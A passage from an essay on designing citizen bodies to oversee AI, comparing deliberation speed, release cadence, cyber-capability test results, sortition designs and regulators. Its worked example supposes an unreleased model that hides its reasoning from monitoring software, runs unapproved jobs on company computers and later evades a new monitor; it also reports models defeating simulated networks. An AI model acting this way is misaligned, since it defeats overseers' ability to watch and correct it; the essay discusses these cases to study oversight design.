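| Recruitment and preparation | 12 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Wait for the next meeting | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning and deliberation | 47 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Writing the report | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Time to an answer** | **61** | **19** | **10** | **2** |
| Official response, at Melbourne's pace | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Decision time** | **91** | **49** | **40** | **32** |

The meeting times for the one-off bodies are OECD averages. Most of the other figures are assumptions. Both standing panels meet for four days, the minimum that the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* advises for informed recommendations. The monthly panel needs two weekends, while the on-call panel meets on consecutive days and writes its report on the last one.

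A permanent panel that meets monthly shortens decision time by nine weeks compared with a one-off jury, and meeting on call cuts another eight. But the official response takes up most of the decision time for both permanent panels. If the law gave the government two weeks to reply, decision time would fall from 40 weeks to 12 for the monthly panel and from 32 weeks to four for the on-call panel. A government with an urgent question would probably answer sooner than Melbourne's council, which was settling a ten-year budget, but without a legal deadline it would not have to.

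An emergency can also stop citizens from meeting. A few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, Ostbelgien's council chose the working conditions of healthcare workers as the subject of its first assembly. The pandemic then forced the organisers to postpone the assembly just as its subject became urgent.

### How quickly models change

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. A panel asked to judge Argon could easily have delivered its verdict after Google had moved the app's users to Neon.

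However, counting releases exaggerates the pace of progress. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, one point more than the previous model, and improved mainly by being cheaper and faster. Releases also come at irregular intervals. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google had still not released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June.

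Changes in what models can do matter more to an overseer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

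By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and no route that the testers had deliberately left open. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so members of the public could not necessarily have gotten the same results. Even so, this was a large advance in less than eight months. An assembly of average length that first met in early April would still have had about three months of meetings left.

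Expert testers could not keep up with AI progress either. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and models solved it the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December. A citizen panel that waited for the published results could not have judged the release until about two weeks after the launch, however quickly it deliberated. A panel that judges releases therefore needs to see test results as soon as the testers have them.

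A ruling on one company's model also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* covers an AISI comparison on 70 hacking tasks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the best closed models of four to five months earlier. At the start of 2025, they were six to ten months behind. If citizens took seven months to restrict a closed model, people might already be able to download something similar. However, the gap was wider in simulated networks, and AISI warns that the comparison does not show whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

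### Rules, releases and incidents

A citizen body could set lasting rules for AI, judge individual releases or respond to incidents, and each job needs a different speed. Members could spend six months on a rule limiting how much a public model may help with hacking, for example, because people's views about acceptable risk change much more slowly than the models do.

An incident may require action within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's run against Zero Energy took as little as five hours and 18 minutes. Nobody could gather a panel, brief it and hold a vote in that time, so officials and company engineers would have to act first, as Xiyue recommends.

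The objection is strongest when a panel has to judge releases. If five companies released models as often as Google did that autumn, there would be 20 releases in seven weeks. A panel that spent four days on each would need 80 days, but seven weeks has only 49. It would have to skip minor updates such as Neon and examine only models that might be dangerous in some new way.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, which advises against public deliberation on questions that are solely technical, need only a yes or no, or require an immediate response. A release decision could meet all three conditions. But governments have put yes-or-no questions to citizens with some success. In 2017, South Korea gave 471 citizens three days to decide whether it should resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming construction,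 and the government did so.

Oregon's reviews of ballot measures show how organisers can cut preparation time. Organisers do not write briefing papers. Members learn which measure they will study when they arrive, then spend about four days questioning the rival campaigns and independent experts. This format also reduces the staff's influence over the evidence, though it favours whichever side has the better-prepared advocates.

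These examples suggest that citizens can answer a narrow question in less than a week if the evidence is ready. But the reactors stayed unfinished while the Koreans deliberated, whereas an AI company may release its model before a panel decides unless the law makes it wait. Česnulaitytė also points out that the Korean format, a deliberative poll, leaves participants no room to influence the process. Longer assemblies spread out their meetings partly so that organisers can find the extra experts and information members ask for. A four-day panel that notices a missing test result on the third day may have to vote without it.

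### How long legislatures take

Elected legislatures are also slow. California's SB 53 took just under a year to pass and take effect. The bill was under consideration by 7 January 2025, became law on 29 September and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

The full effort took nearly two years. It began in February 2024 with a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed after the legislature passed it. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* explains that the original version would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. Legislators got SB 53 through quickly after reducing the demands on companies. It relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

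The European Union's AI Act has taken much longer. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024 and the last rules are due to apply in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). During the negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Europe's standards bodies then missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards companies would use to show they were complying. In mid-2026 the EU postponed some rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready, and by October only one had been published.

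An assembly that meets for 47 weeks does not look slow by comparison. But if it can only recommend a law, the total must include the legislature's time. The 61 weeks in the table plus the time SB 53 took would come to more than two years. The comparison with legislatures therefore favors only a body whose decisions can take effect without a new law, and critics worry most about the lack of accountability of such bodies.

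### What delay costs and what it buys

Opponents of slow oversight point out that delaying a model also delays its benefits. A model that is good at finding security flaws could help defenders as well as attackers, so holding it back might leave some flaws unfixed for longer. Companies in other countries might also keep developing models while one country's citizens deliberate.

Concern about competition can delay the rules as well as the models. The EU presented its 2026 amendments partly as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), a critic who thinks the AI Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only bought itself more time. Companies got later deadlines for some rules without knowing whether the rules would improve.

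Landemore and Tang, by contrast, see slowing down as a reason for oversight, and a review that applied to every company would provide the shared slowdown they want. This argument holds only if rivals wait too. If one country delayed one company's model while similar models went on sale elsewhere, the company would lose customers and the public would be little safer.

Suppose a review delays a model's release by w weeks, and each week of delay loses benefits worth B. There is a probability p that the model would cause a disaster with harm H, and the review catches a fraction r of such models. The review is worth the delay if p × r × H is greater than w × B.

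If each week of review loses $50 million, the chance of disaster is 1% and the review catches half of the dangerous models, a four-week review would be worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $40 billion. For a 40-week review, the threshold would be $400 billion. It would still be $200 billion even if the longer review caught every dangerous model.

These numbers are invented, but they show why speed matters even to someone who cares mainly about safety, because a quick review is worth holding for many more kinds of risk than a slow one. The numbers also show why minor updates and major advances need different treatment. Users would have lost little if Neon had been delayed, since the previous model was nearly as good, but reviewing Neon would probably have prevented little harm.

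### Thresholds, on-call panels and temporary decisions

Members can save the most time by deciding in advance what should happen when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI already has its own thresholds, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. AISI's results supported that rating. But a company that sets its own thresholds also chooses the consequences of crossing them, and can change either later. A citizen body could set both the thresholds and the consequences. For example, it could require that a model able to break into a well-defended network without help stay off public sale until an independent tester confirms that its safeguards work.

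Such a rule should describe the dangerous ability and leave the choice of test to experts, because tests go out of date. Zero Energy was AISI's hardest test when it was built, but checking whether a model solves it no longer reveals which of OpenAI's latest two models is more dangerous. Choosing the test would give experts considerable discretion, because an easier test would bring more models under the rule than a harder one. They should have to publish their reasons whenever they replace a test, and members should be able to object.

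Some cases will not fit any threshold, and an on-call panel could handle those. The nearest precedent is a planning panel in Toronto, whose 28 members trained for four days and then advised city planners for two years. They met for 11 full days, or about once every nine or ten weeks, which would not be nearly often enough for urgent questions about AI.

Members of an AI panel would need to be available within days. Shift workers and parents of young children would find this hardest, so the panel could end up with too many retired people and others with flexible schedules. A rota would help. If 300 trained citizens were each on call for one month a year, 25 would be available at any time and could arrange leave and childcare beforehand. The law would have to protect their jobs and replace their wages. But with only 25 members, chance alone could shift the result of a close vote by about 20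 percentage points in either direction. A panel that small should make only temporary decisions, which a larger group would later confirm or reverse.

When even a few days is too long, officials could act alone and have citizens review the decision afterwards. For instance, an official might order a company to pause a release, with the order lapsing after 14 days unless a citizen panel confirmed it. Because the officials will want the panel to uphold their decision, it should also hear from the company and an outside expert, who could argue against the order. Officials should need new evidence to issue a second order about the same model, or they could turn a two-week pause into a ban by repeatedly renewing it.

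Temporary powers suit reversible decisions. A company can still release a model after a two-week delay, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The law should therefore let officials provisionally block an open-weight release, but not provisionally approve one.

Expiry dates would stop old decisions from governing models that the decision-makers did not foresee. Frazier's two-year limit is reasonable for a statement of values but too long for a ruling on hacking. A ruling made in April 2026, when the best model could sometimes defeat a weakly defended network, would remain in force until April 2028. A six-month limit would better match the recent pace of change.

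Short expiry dates create work, though. If a panel made ten rulings a year and renewed all of them every six months, after three years it would have 30 rulings in force and 60 renewals a year. It could renew related rulings together, or hold a full hearing only when someone contested a renewal.

The law also has to say what happens if members miss the date. If a restriction ends, the company benefits from delaying the review, for example by handing over evidence late, but if a permission ends, the company has a reason to cooperate. Permissions should therefore lapse automatically, while restrictions should continue for a short fixed period in which the panel must vote.

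### AI-assisted deliberation

AI itself might help citizens deliberate faster. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model used these to draft a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

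Models have improved greatly since then, and plans for using them have become more ambitious. Tessler and colleagues worked with small groups, while Landemore's August 2026 proposal would begin with a mass consultation through the AI companies' chatbots.

Such tools could probably save the most time on reading. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly received 13,075 submissions about abortion, so organisers gave members a random sample of 300. An AI system could summarise every submission overnight and show members which arguments the sample had missed. It could also draft a briefing in a day, although experts would still have to check it. But it would not make the government reply sooner, and members would still need time to question witnesses and change their minds. Preparation and report writing take up only four of the monthly panel's 40 weeks.

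The company that makes the tool may also be one that the citizens oversee. DeepMind builds the Gemini models, so if a panel used DeepMind's mediator to discuss a Gemini release, the company's software would help write the verdict on its own maker's product. The software could favour the company without anyone intending it, for example by repeatedly changing "serious concern" to "some concern". Members would probably reject a draft that reversed their meaning, but might accept one that was slightly too mild, especially late on the last day.

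The body could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. This would keep members' discussions and any confidential documents away from the companies, and a model several months behind the best should be good enough to summarise submissions. Its developer might still be a company under review, so staff could give the same submissions to a second model from a rival developer and show members where the two summaries differed. They should also keep the original submissions beside each summary, so that a member who suspects an objection has been softened can check what people wrote.

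## How the safeguards conflict, and how the alternatives compare

Speeding up a citizen body usually means letting officials act first or asking fewer people to decide, and both make the body easier to steer. Most other safeguards have side effects too.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it puts at risk | Can designers ease the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer terms | Members' knowledge | Lobbyists have more time to befriend members | Only by giving the final decision to someone else |
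| A strong secretariat | Records and continuity | Staff can steer members | Partly, by separating record-keeping from briefing |
| Secret evidence for a few cleared members | Access to company files | The public cannot check the body's reasons | Yes for secrets that expire, hardly at all for dangerous technical detail |
| Emergency powers for officials | Speed | Decisions move from members to staff | Largely, if orders lapse quickly and citizens set the limits beforehand |
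| Hearings, court review and legislative override | Accountability | Speed | Yes for reversible decisions, hardly at all for others |
| Guaranteed funding | Independence from funders | Legislators lose an easy way to discipline a bad body | Partly, by requiring a separate recorded vote |

Designers can ease a conflict between two demands by assigning them to different people or meeting them at different times. Emergency powers are the easiest case, because an official can suspend a model today and a panel can review the order next week. A strong secretariat is harder to fix. If one employee keeps the register of companies' promises and another writes the briefings, no single person can both hide a promise and explain why it no longer matters, but the two still share an office and probably a director.

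In any single body, longer terms give members more time to use what they have learned, but also give lobbyists more time to benefit from members' trust. Suppose a new member needs six months to become useful, and a lobbyist needs the same six months to win that member's trust. Extending terms from 18 months to three years increases the member's useful time from 12 months to 30, but the lobbyist has the member's trust for all of those months.

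Some conflicts over secrecy disappear with time. If members block a model because its safeguards have a flaw, they can publish their full reasons once the company has fixed it. But the public will never see the best evidence for blocking a model because it wrote usable instructions for a biological weapon.

Reviewing a decision afterwards saves time only if someone can still undo it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so reviewers have to examine an open-weight model before its release.

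Guaranteed funding protects an oversight body from legislators whether they are hostile to a good body or have sensible objections to a bad one, and the law's drafters cannot know in advance which will be the case.

Adding safeguards also makes a body more complicated, which can make it easier to manipulate. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics*, an interview study of the Ostbelgien model, finds that the model's complex procedures leave considerable room for capture and that scant media coverage makes it more vulnerable. It also finds that separating powers significantly reduces the threat. But separating powers usually requires more procedures, which add to the complexity.

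### Dividing the work among several bodies

In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013), Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, argues that these conflicts are inherent in any plan that gives every task to one body chosen by lot. For example, short terms help prevent corruption but limit expertise, and discussion helps people solve problems but can lead them into groupthink. He would give tasks that need opposite qualities to different bodies.

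The idea comes from Athens, where the Assembly could no longer pass laws by itself after a reform at the end of the fifth century BCE. It could only call for a panel of 1,001 citizens, drawn by lot for that purpose, to accept or reject each new law. This let Athenians reconsider proposals that a skilled speaker had pushed through a crowd.

Bouricius's plan is for making laws, so a suitable AI example is a general rule about how companies must monitor unreleased models. An Agenda Council, chosen by lot from willing citizens, would decide that the subject needed a rule but would not help write it. According to newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition*, a summary of the plan, Agenda Council members would draw a salary and serve three years. Citizens could also force a subject onto the agenda by petition. A separate Rules Council would set the number of signatures required, because the Agenda Council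 might set it too high to protect its own influence.

Anyone interested could then join an Interest Panel of about a dozen people to draft a proposal. AI engineers might form one panel and safety campaigners another. Their drafts would go to a Review Panel of perhaps 150 people, chosen by lot and working full time for about three years. Its members would question experts and combine the best ideas into one bill, much as a legislative committee does. Volunteers could not choose which subject they reviewed, so a company could not fill the AI Review Panel with its supporters.

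A Policy Jury of at least 400 people, called for that bill alone, would make the final decision. Jurors would hear the case for and against the bill, then vote by secret ballot without discussing it. Service would be nominally compulsory, with exemptions for hardship, and would last no more than about a week. An Oversight Council, also chosen by lot, would handle complaints that staff had presented a bill unfairly, and would probably hire and dismiss those staff.

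This arrangement removes much of the conflict between letting members gain knowledge and protecting them from capture. Review Panel members would have time to learn the subject, but a lobbyist who spent two years befriending them would have to persuade a jury that had not yet been chosen. The Oversight Council also eases the conflict over a strong secretariat. Its members would concentrate on how staff behaved, so they could learn to recognise a slanted briefing, and they would have no policy of their own to defend.

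However, some power would move to the Review Panel, which drafts the bills. Because a Policy Jury could only accept or reject a bill, it could block an extreme rule but could not make the panel write a strong one. Landa and Pevnick warned that, with panels of this kind, whoever drafts the proposal can offer the smallest improvement that jurors will accept. A company would therefore concentrate on influencing the Review Panel, whose members serve long enough to make building relationships with them worthwhile.

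Secrets are harder to keep with so many people. Jurors would seldom need confidential evidence to vote on a general rule, but they might need it to judge a particular model. If each of 400 people had a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 98%.

Bouricius says the traditional idea of a representative's accountability does not apply to Policy Jurors, who should vote for what they think best, like jurors in a trial. That does not answer Lafont's complaint that everyone else has to defer to them. Involving more bodies also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake.

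The plan also needs many people and several handovers. Ten Interest Panels, one Review Panel and one Policy Jury would involve about 670 people for a single rule, not counting the three councils. If setting the agenda took four weeks, drafting eight, review 12 and the jury two, the rule would be ready in 26 weeks, which is reasonable for a general standard. If the jury rejected it, another 12 weeks of revision by the Review Panel and two weeks for a second jury would bring the total to 40 weeks.

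Landemore would instead divide the work by speed. Her chatbot consultation would produce an interim draft within months, and slower assemblies would then revise it. Some statement of principles would therefore exist even if AI advanced faster than she expected. But the assemblies might accept too much of a poor draft, even over several rounds of careful deliberation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that citizens' assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive, and tend to treat them almost like mathematical problems.

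Bouricius recommends starting with a small project and a narrow task, and does not expect every government to adopt all of his bodies. He thinks one council could do all the supervisory work in a single town. For AI, the most useful part to copy may be his separation of the people who keep institutional memory from those who make decisions.

### One incident under two designs

Suppose an AI developer reports confidentially that an unreleased model hid its reasoning from monitoring software and ran unapproved jobs on the company's computers for three days. The company has installed a new monitor and wants to resume using the model for its own research. A citizen body with legal power over internal use must decide whether to allow this.

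Design A is a council of 24 citizens with two-year terms. Six members leave every six months, and the council has 30 permanent staff. Design B is an office of six people that calls juries of 25 from a pool of trained citizens. It resembles Connected by Data's idea of an expert group with a budget to commission deliberation, except that its juries can make binding decisions.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
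|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the report arrives | Technical staff read it and alert the chair | A duty officer reads it and calls an outside evaluator |
| Day 1: emergency order | The director suspends use of the model for 14 days | The head of the office does the same |
| Days 2–7: evidence | Seven cleared members read the computer logs, and the other 17 get a summary | An auditor certifies a summary, and a cleared advocate challenges it |
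| Decision | The council meets on days 8 and 9 | A jury sits from day 8 to day 11 |
| Six months later | 18 of the 24 members are still in office | The jurors have gone home, and the office checks on the company |

Someone decides which incident reports are serious before any citizen is involved, and that may be the most important decision. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. Reading 20,000 incident reports a year, at an hour each, would occupy about 11 full-time employees. Design A could manage that, but it would use a third of its staff. Design B's office would have to rely on the companies' own severity ratings or pay an outside evaluator to read the reports.

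Under both designs, staff decide which incidents citizens hear about. The council or a jury could check this work by reading a random sample of the reports staff had set aside. If staff had wrongly dismissed 2% of those reports, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one wrongly dismissed report.

Under both designs, an official acts first by emergency order, so the important difference is who sets the limits on that order. Design A's council could set them in advance and review the official's conduct afterwards, as Xiyue recommends. Design B would need an earlier jury or the legislature to set them, because the jury that hears the case would not exist yet.

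Design A's citizens see more of the original evidence. Seven of them can read the logs and notice, for instance, that the model had tried the same trick a week earlier. Design B's jurors have no time to look into the background, so they depend on the auditor's summary and the advocate's objections to it. An outside evaluator could help. Landemore and Tang report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Here, the evaluator should work for the office, not the developer.

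Council members would also remember more than jurors without help. Suppose the company had promised eight months earlier to improve its monitoring. At least 12 of the 24 members would have been in office at the time, and one of them would probably mention the promise. No juror in Design B would know about it unless the office included it in the evidence.

Design B's six staff have more influence than their number suggests, because they hold all the institution's memory, frame the question and select the auditor. Design A's 30 staff have more ways to steer a meeting, but they answer to members who have watched them work for months. Design B could borrow Bouricius's Oversight Council and have a dozen citizens supervise the office without hearing any cases. Without such a council, nobody chosen by lot would stay long enough to notice if the office always called the same witnesses.

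Lobbyists would find Design B's jurors much harder to influence before a vote. The company can study Design A's 24 members for up to two years, knowing they will decide, but it learns who Design B's jurors are only about a week before they vote, if at all.

Both designs finish before the emergency order lapses. The council decides two days sooner, a small advantage, because its members already know the subject and the company. The advantage grows if the company hands over its logs late, say on day 12. The council can meet again the following weekend, but the jurors have already voted, so the office has to recall them or start again with new ones. A late document should therefore extend the suspension automatically.

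The luck of the draw matters a great deal in groups this small, and it affects the designs differently. If Design A's lottery produced an unusually cautious council, the council would probably stay too cautious for months, until enough new members had joined. Design B's errors would vary from jury to jury and roughly balance out, but two companies with identical incidents might get opposite verdicts. This would happen about half the time if the public were evenly split. Companies could reasonably call this unfair, so jurors would at least need to see earlier verdicts on similar cases.

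Suppose the citizens let the company resume if an engineer reviews the model's activity every day. Six months later the model evades the new monitor as well, and the daily reviews turn out to have stopped after a month. A legislative committee could ask the 18 council members still in office why they did not check. In Design B the jurors had no power to check after they went home, so the head of the office should answer for the lapse. The law has to say so beforehand. Otherwise the office will blame the jurors, who will reply that they saw only a summary.

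Design B is better for reaching a single verdict that a company badly wants to influence, while Design A is better for making sure the company complies with it. For incidents inside AI companies, ensuring compliance may be most of the work. A standing council could leave the verdict to a jury and handle the follow-up itself. This would take as long as Design B and cost more than either design, but it would separate institutional memory from decision-making with only two groups of citizens instead of Bouricius's six kinds of body.

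### Committees, regulators and one-off assemblies

Several critics would rather improve existing institutions than create a permanent citizen body. Boswell, Hendriks and Ercan, in *Beyond citizens’ assemblies*, want reformers to consider how to mend democracy as a whole, not just how to design new forums. In the United States, that could start with Congress. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends a technology committee in each chamber with its own expert staff, so that legislators would depend less on lobbyists for information. Each chamber could create one by passing a resolution, but existing committees might resist giving up their power over technology.

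Congress has overseen a secret and dangerous technology this way before. It created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber, and the law required the government's Atomic Energy Commission to keep them fully informed. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 later suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The committee's history shows that elected members can learn a technical subject and handle its secrets. But its members also became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear power, and voters could hardly correct this because they could not see much of what the committee saw. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

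Other critics prefer a regulator. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based rules for AI research itself, because the incidents of summer 2026 involved models that companies had not yet released. They argue that companies cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended or stay inside its sandbox, the isolated computer system used for testing. Deciding which controls a particular experiment needs requires specialists, whom a regulator could employ for years.

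A regulator can still end up serving its industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sunstein takes as a model for AI. Austin describes a similar problem today. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, has joined a presidential task force that manages the government's relations with them. An official at the same agency said the country had to win the race to superintelligence.

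Frazier has a different complaint about appointed experts, based on the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. Its members are elite lawyers, former policymakers and people from large civil society groups, with no direct connection to Meta's users. Observers also think it chooses cases based on what is in the headlines. A company's own board is a poor guide to how a public regulator would work, because a regulator answers to elected politicians. But a regulator still couldn't learn from expertise in AI how much risk the public is willing to accept.

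A one-off assembly can answer that kind of question without becoming another permanent institution. European Alternatives reports that in a debate about a standing assembly for the European Union, opponents accepted that permanent assemblies might suit cities such as Paris, but thought another body would make an already complicated union worse. AI oversight could face the same objection in the United States, where state offices, federal agencies and private auditors already share the work.

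Defenders of permanence reply that whoever has the power to call a one-off assembly can choose to call it only when convenient. Courant (2022) warns in *Institutionalizing deliberative mini-publics* that this instability invites arbitrary and opportunistic use. DemocracyNext's *The European Citizens’ Assembly* makes the same point about Europe, and adds that a standing assembly could learn over time. Evidence on who controls the agenda supports them. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that public officials had chosen the topics of most of the deliberative exercises they studied. Only 14 examples involved permanent arrangements.

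Even an assembly that officials have promised may never meet. Geneva's parliament cancelled one planned for 2026 because it lacked a clear mandate, according to the political scientist Yanina Welp. A permanent assembly on AI with an equally vague mandate would be just as easy to close, and it would cost more to run. Welp doubts that such assemblies can restore trust in institutions or stop populism, though she thinks they can help people find compromises.

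The table compares the four institutions on the objections examined so far, assuming each is reasonably well run. The times for one-off assemblies come from the earlier estimate.

| Objection | Standing citizen body | Elected committee | Expert regulator | One-off assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of knowledge | Members leave within a few years | Small, unless term limits apply | Small, unless companies hire the staff away | Nobody remains afterwards |
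| Capture | Through staff, briefings and job offers | Through campaign money and lobbying | Through dependence on company information and hopes of an industry job | Through whoever sets the question |
| Access to secrets | Difficult without vetting | Easier, because there are few members | Easiest | Most difficult |
| Removal by voters | None, though legislators can override it | Direct, at elections | Indirect, through the government | None, but it usually only advises |
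| Speed | Days for a trained panel, months for a new rule | Weeks for a hearing, often a year or more for a law | Hours for an order, sometimes years for a rule | About 19 to 61 weeks |

On these five objections alone, a standing citizen body is not the best choice. A regulator retains more knowledge, can see more secrets and can act faster, while an elected committee is easier for voters to punish. The citizen body does better only on some forms of capture, since its members need no campaign donations and most of them will never work in the industry. But it compares well with one-off assemblies because it can follow a company over time and does not need a politician's permission to meet.

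The case for citizens is therefore strongest for tasks where experts have no special authority or officials have a conflict of interest. The two jobs Xiyue would give assemblies, deciding which risks to accept and reviewing officials' conduct, are both of this kind. An elected committee could hold hearings on the citizens' conclusions and turn them into law, powers the citizens lack.

Carnegie UK proposes writing citizen panels into parliament's own rules and procedures, to help its members work with the public. A committee responsible for AI could then call a panel when it needed one, without creating a new institution for legislators to fund and supervise. But the committee might choose not to call one about a company that employed thousands of its members' constituents. It would find such questions harder to avoid if citizens had a right to force a panel by petition, like the one Bouricius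 gives them over his Agenda Council.
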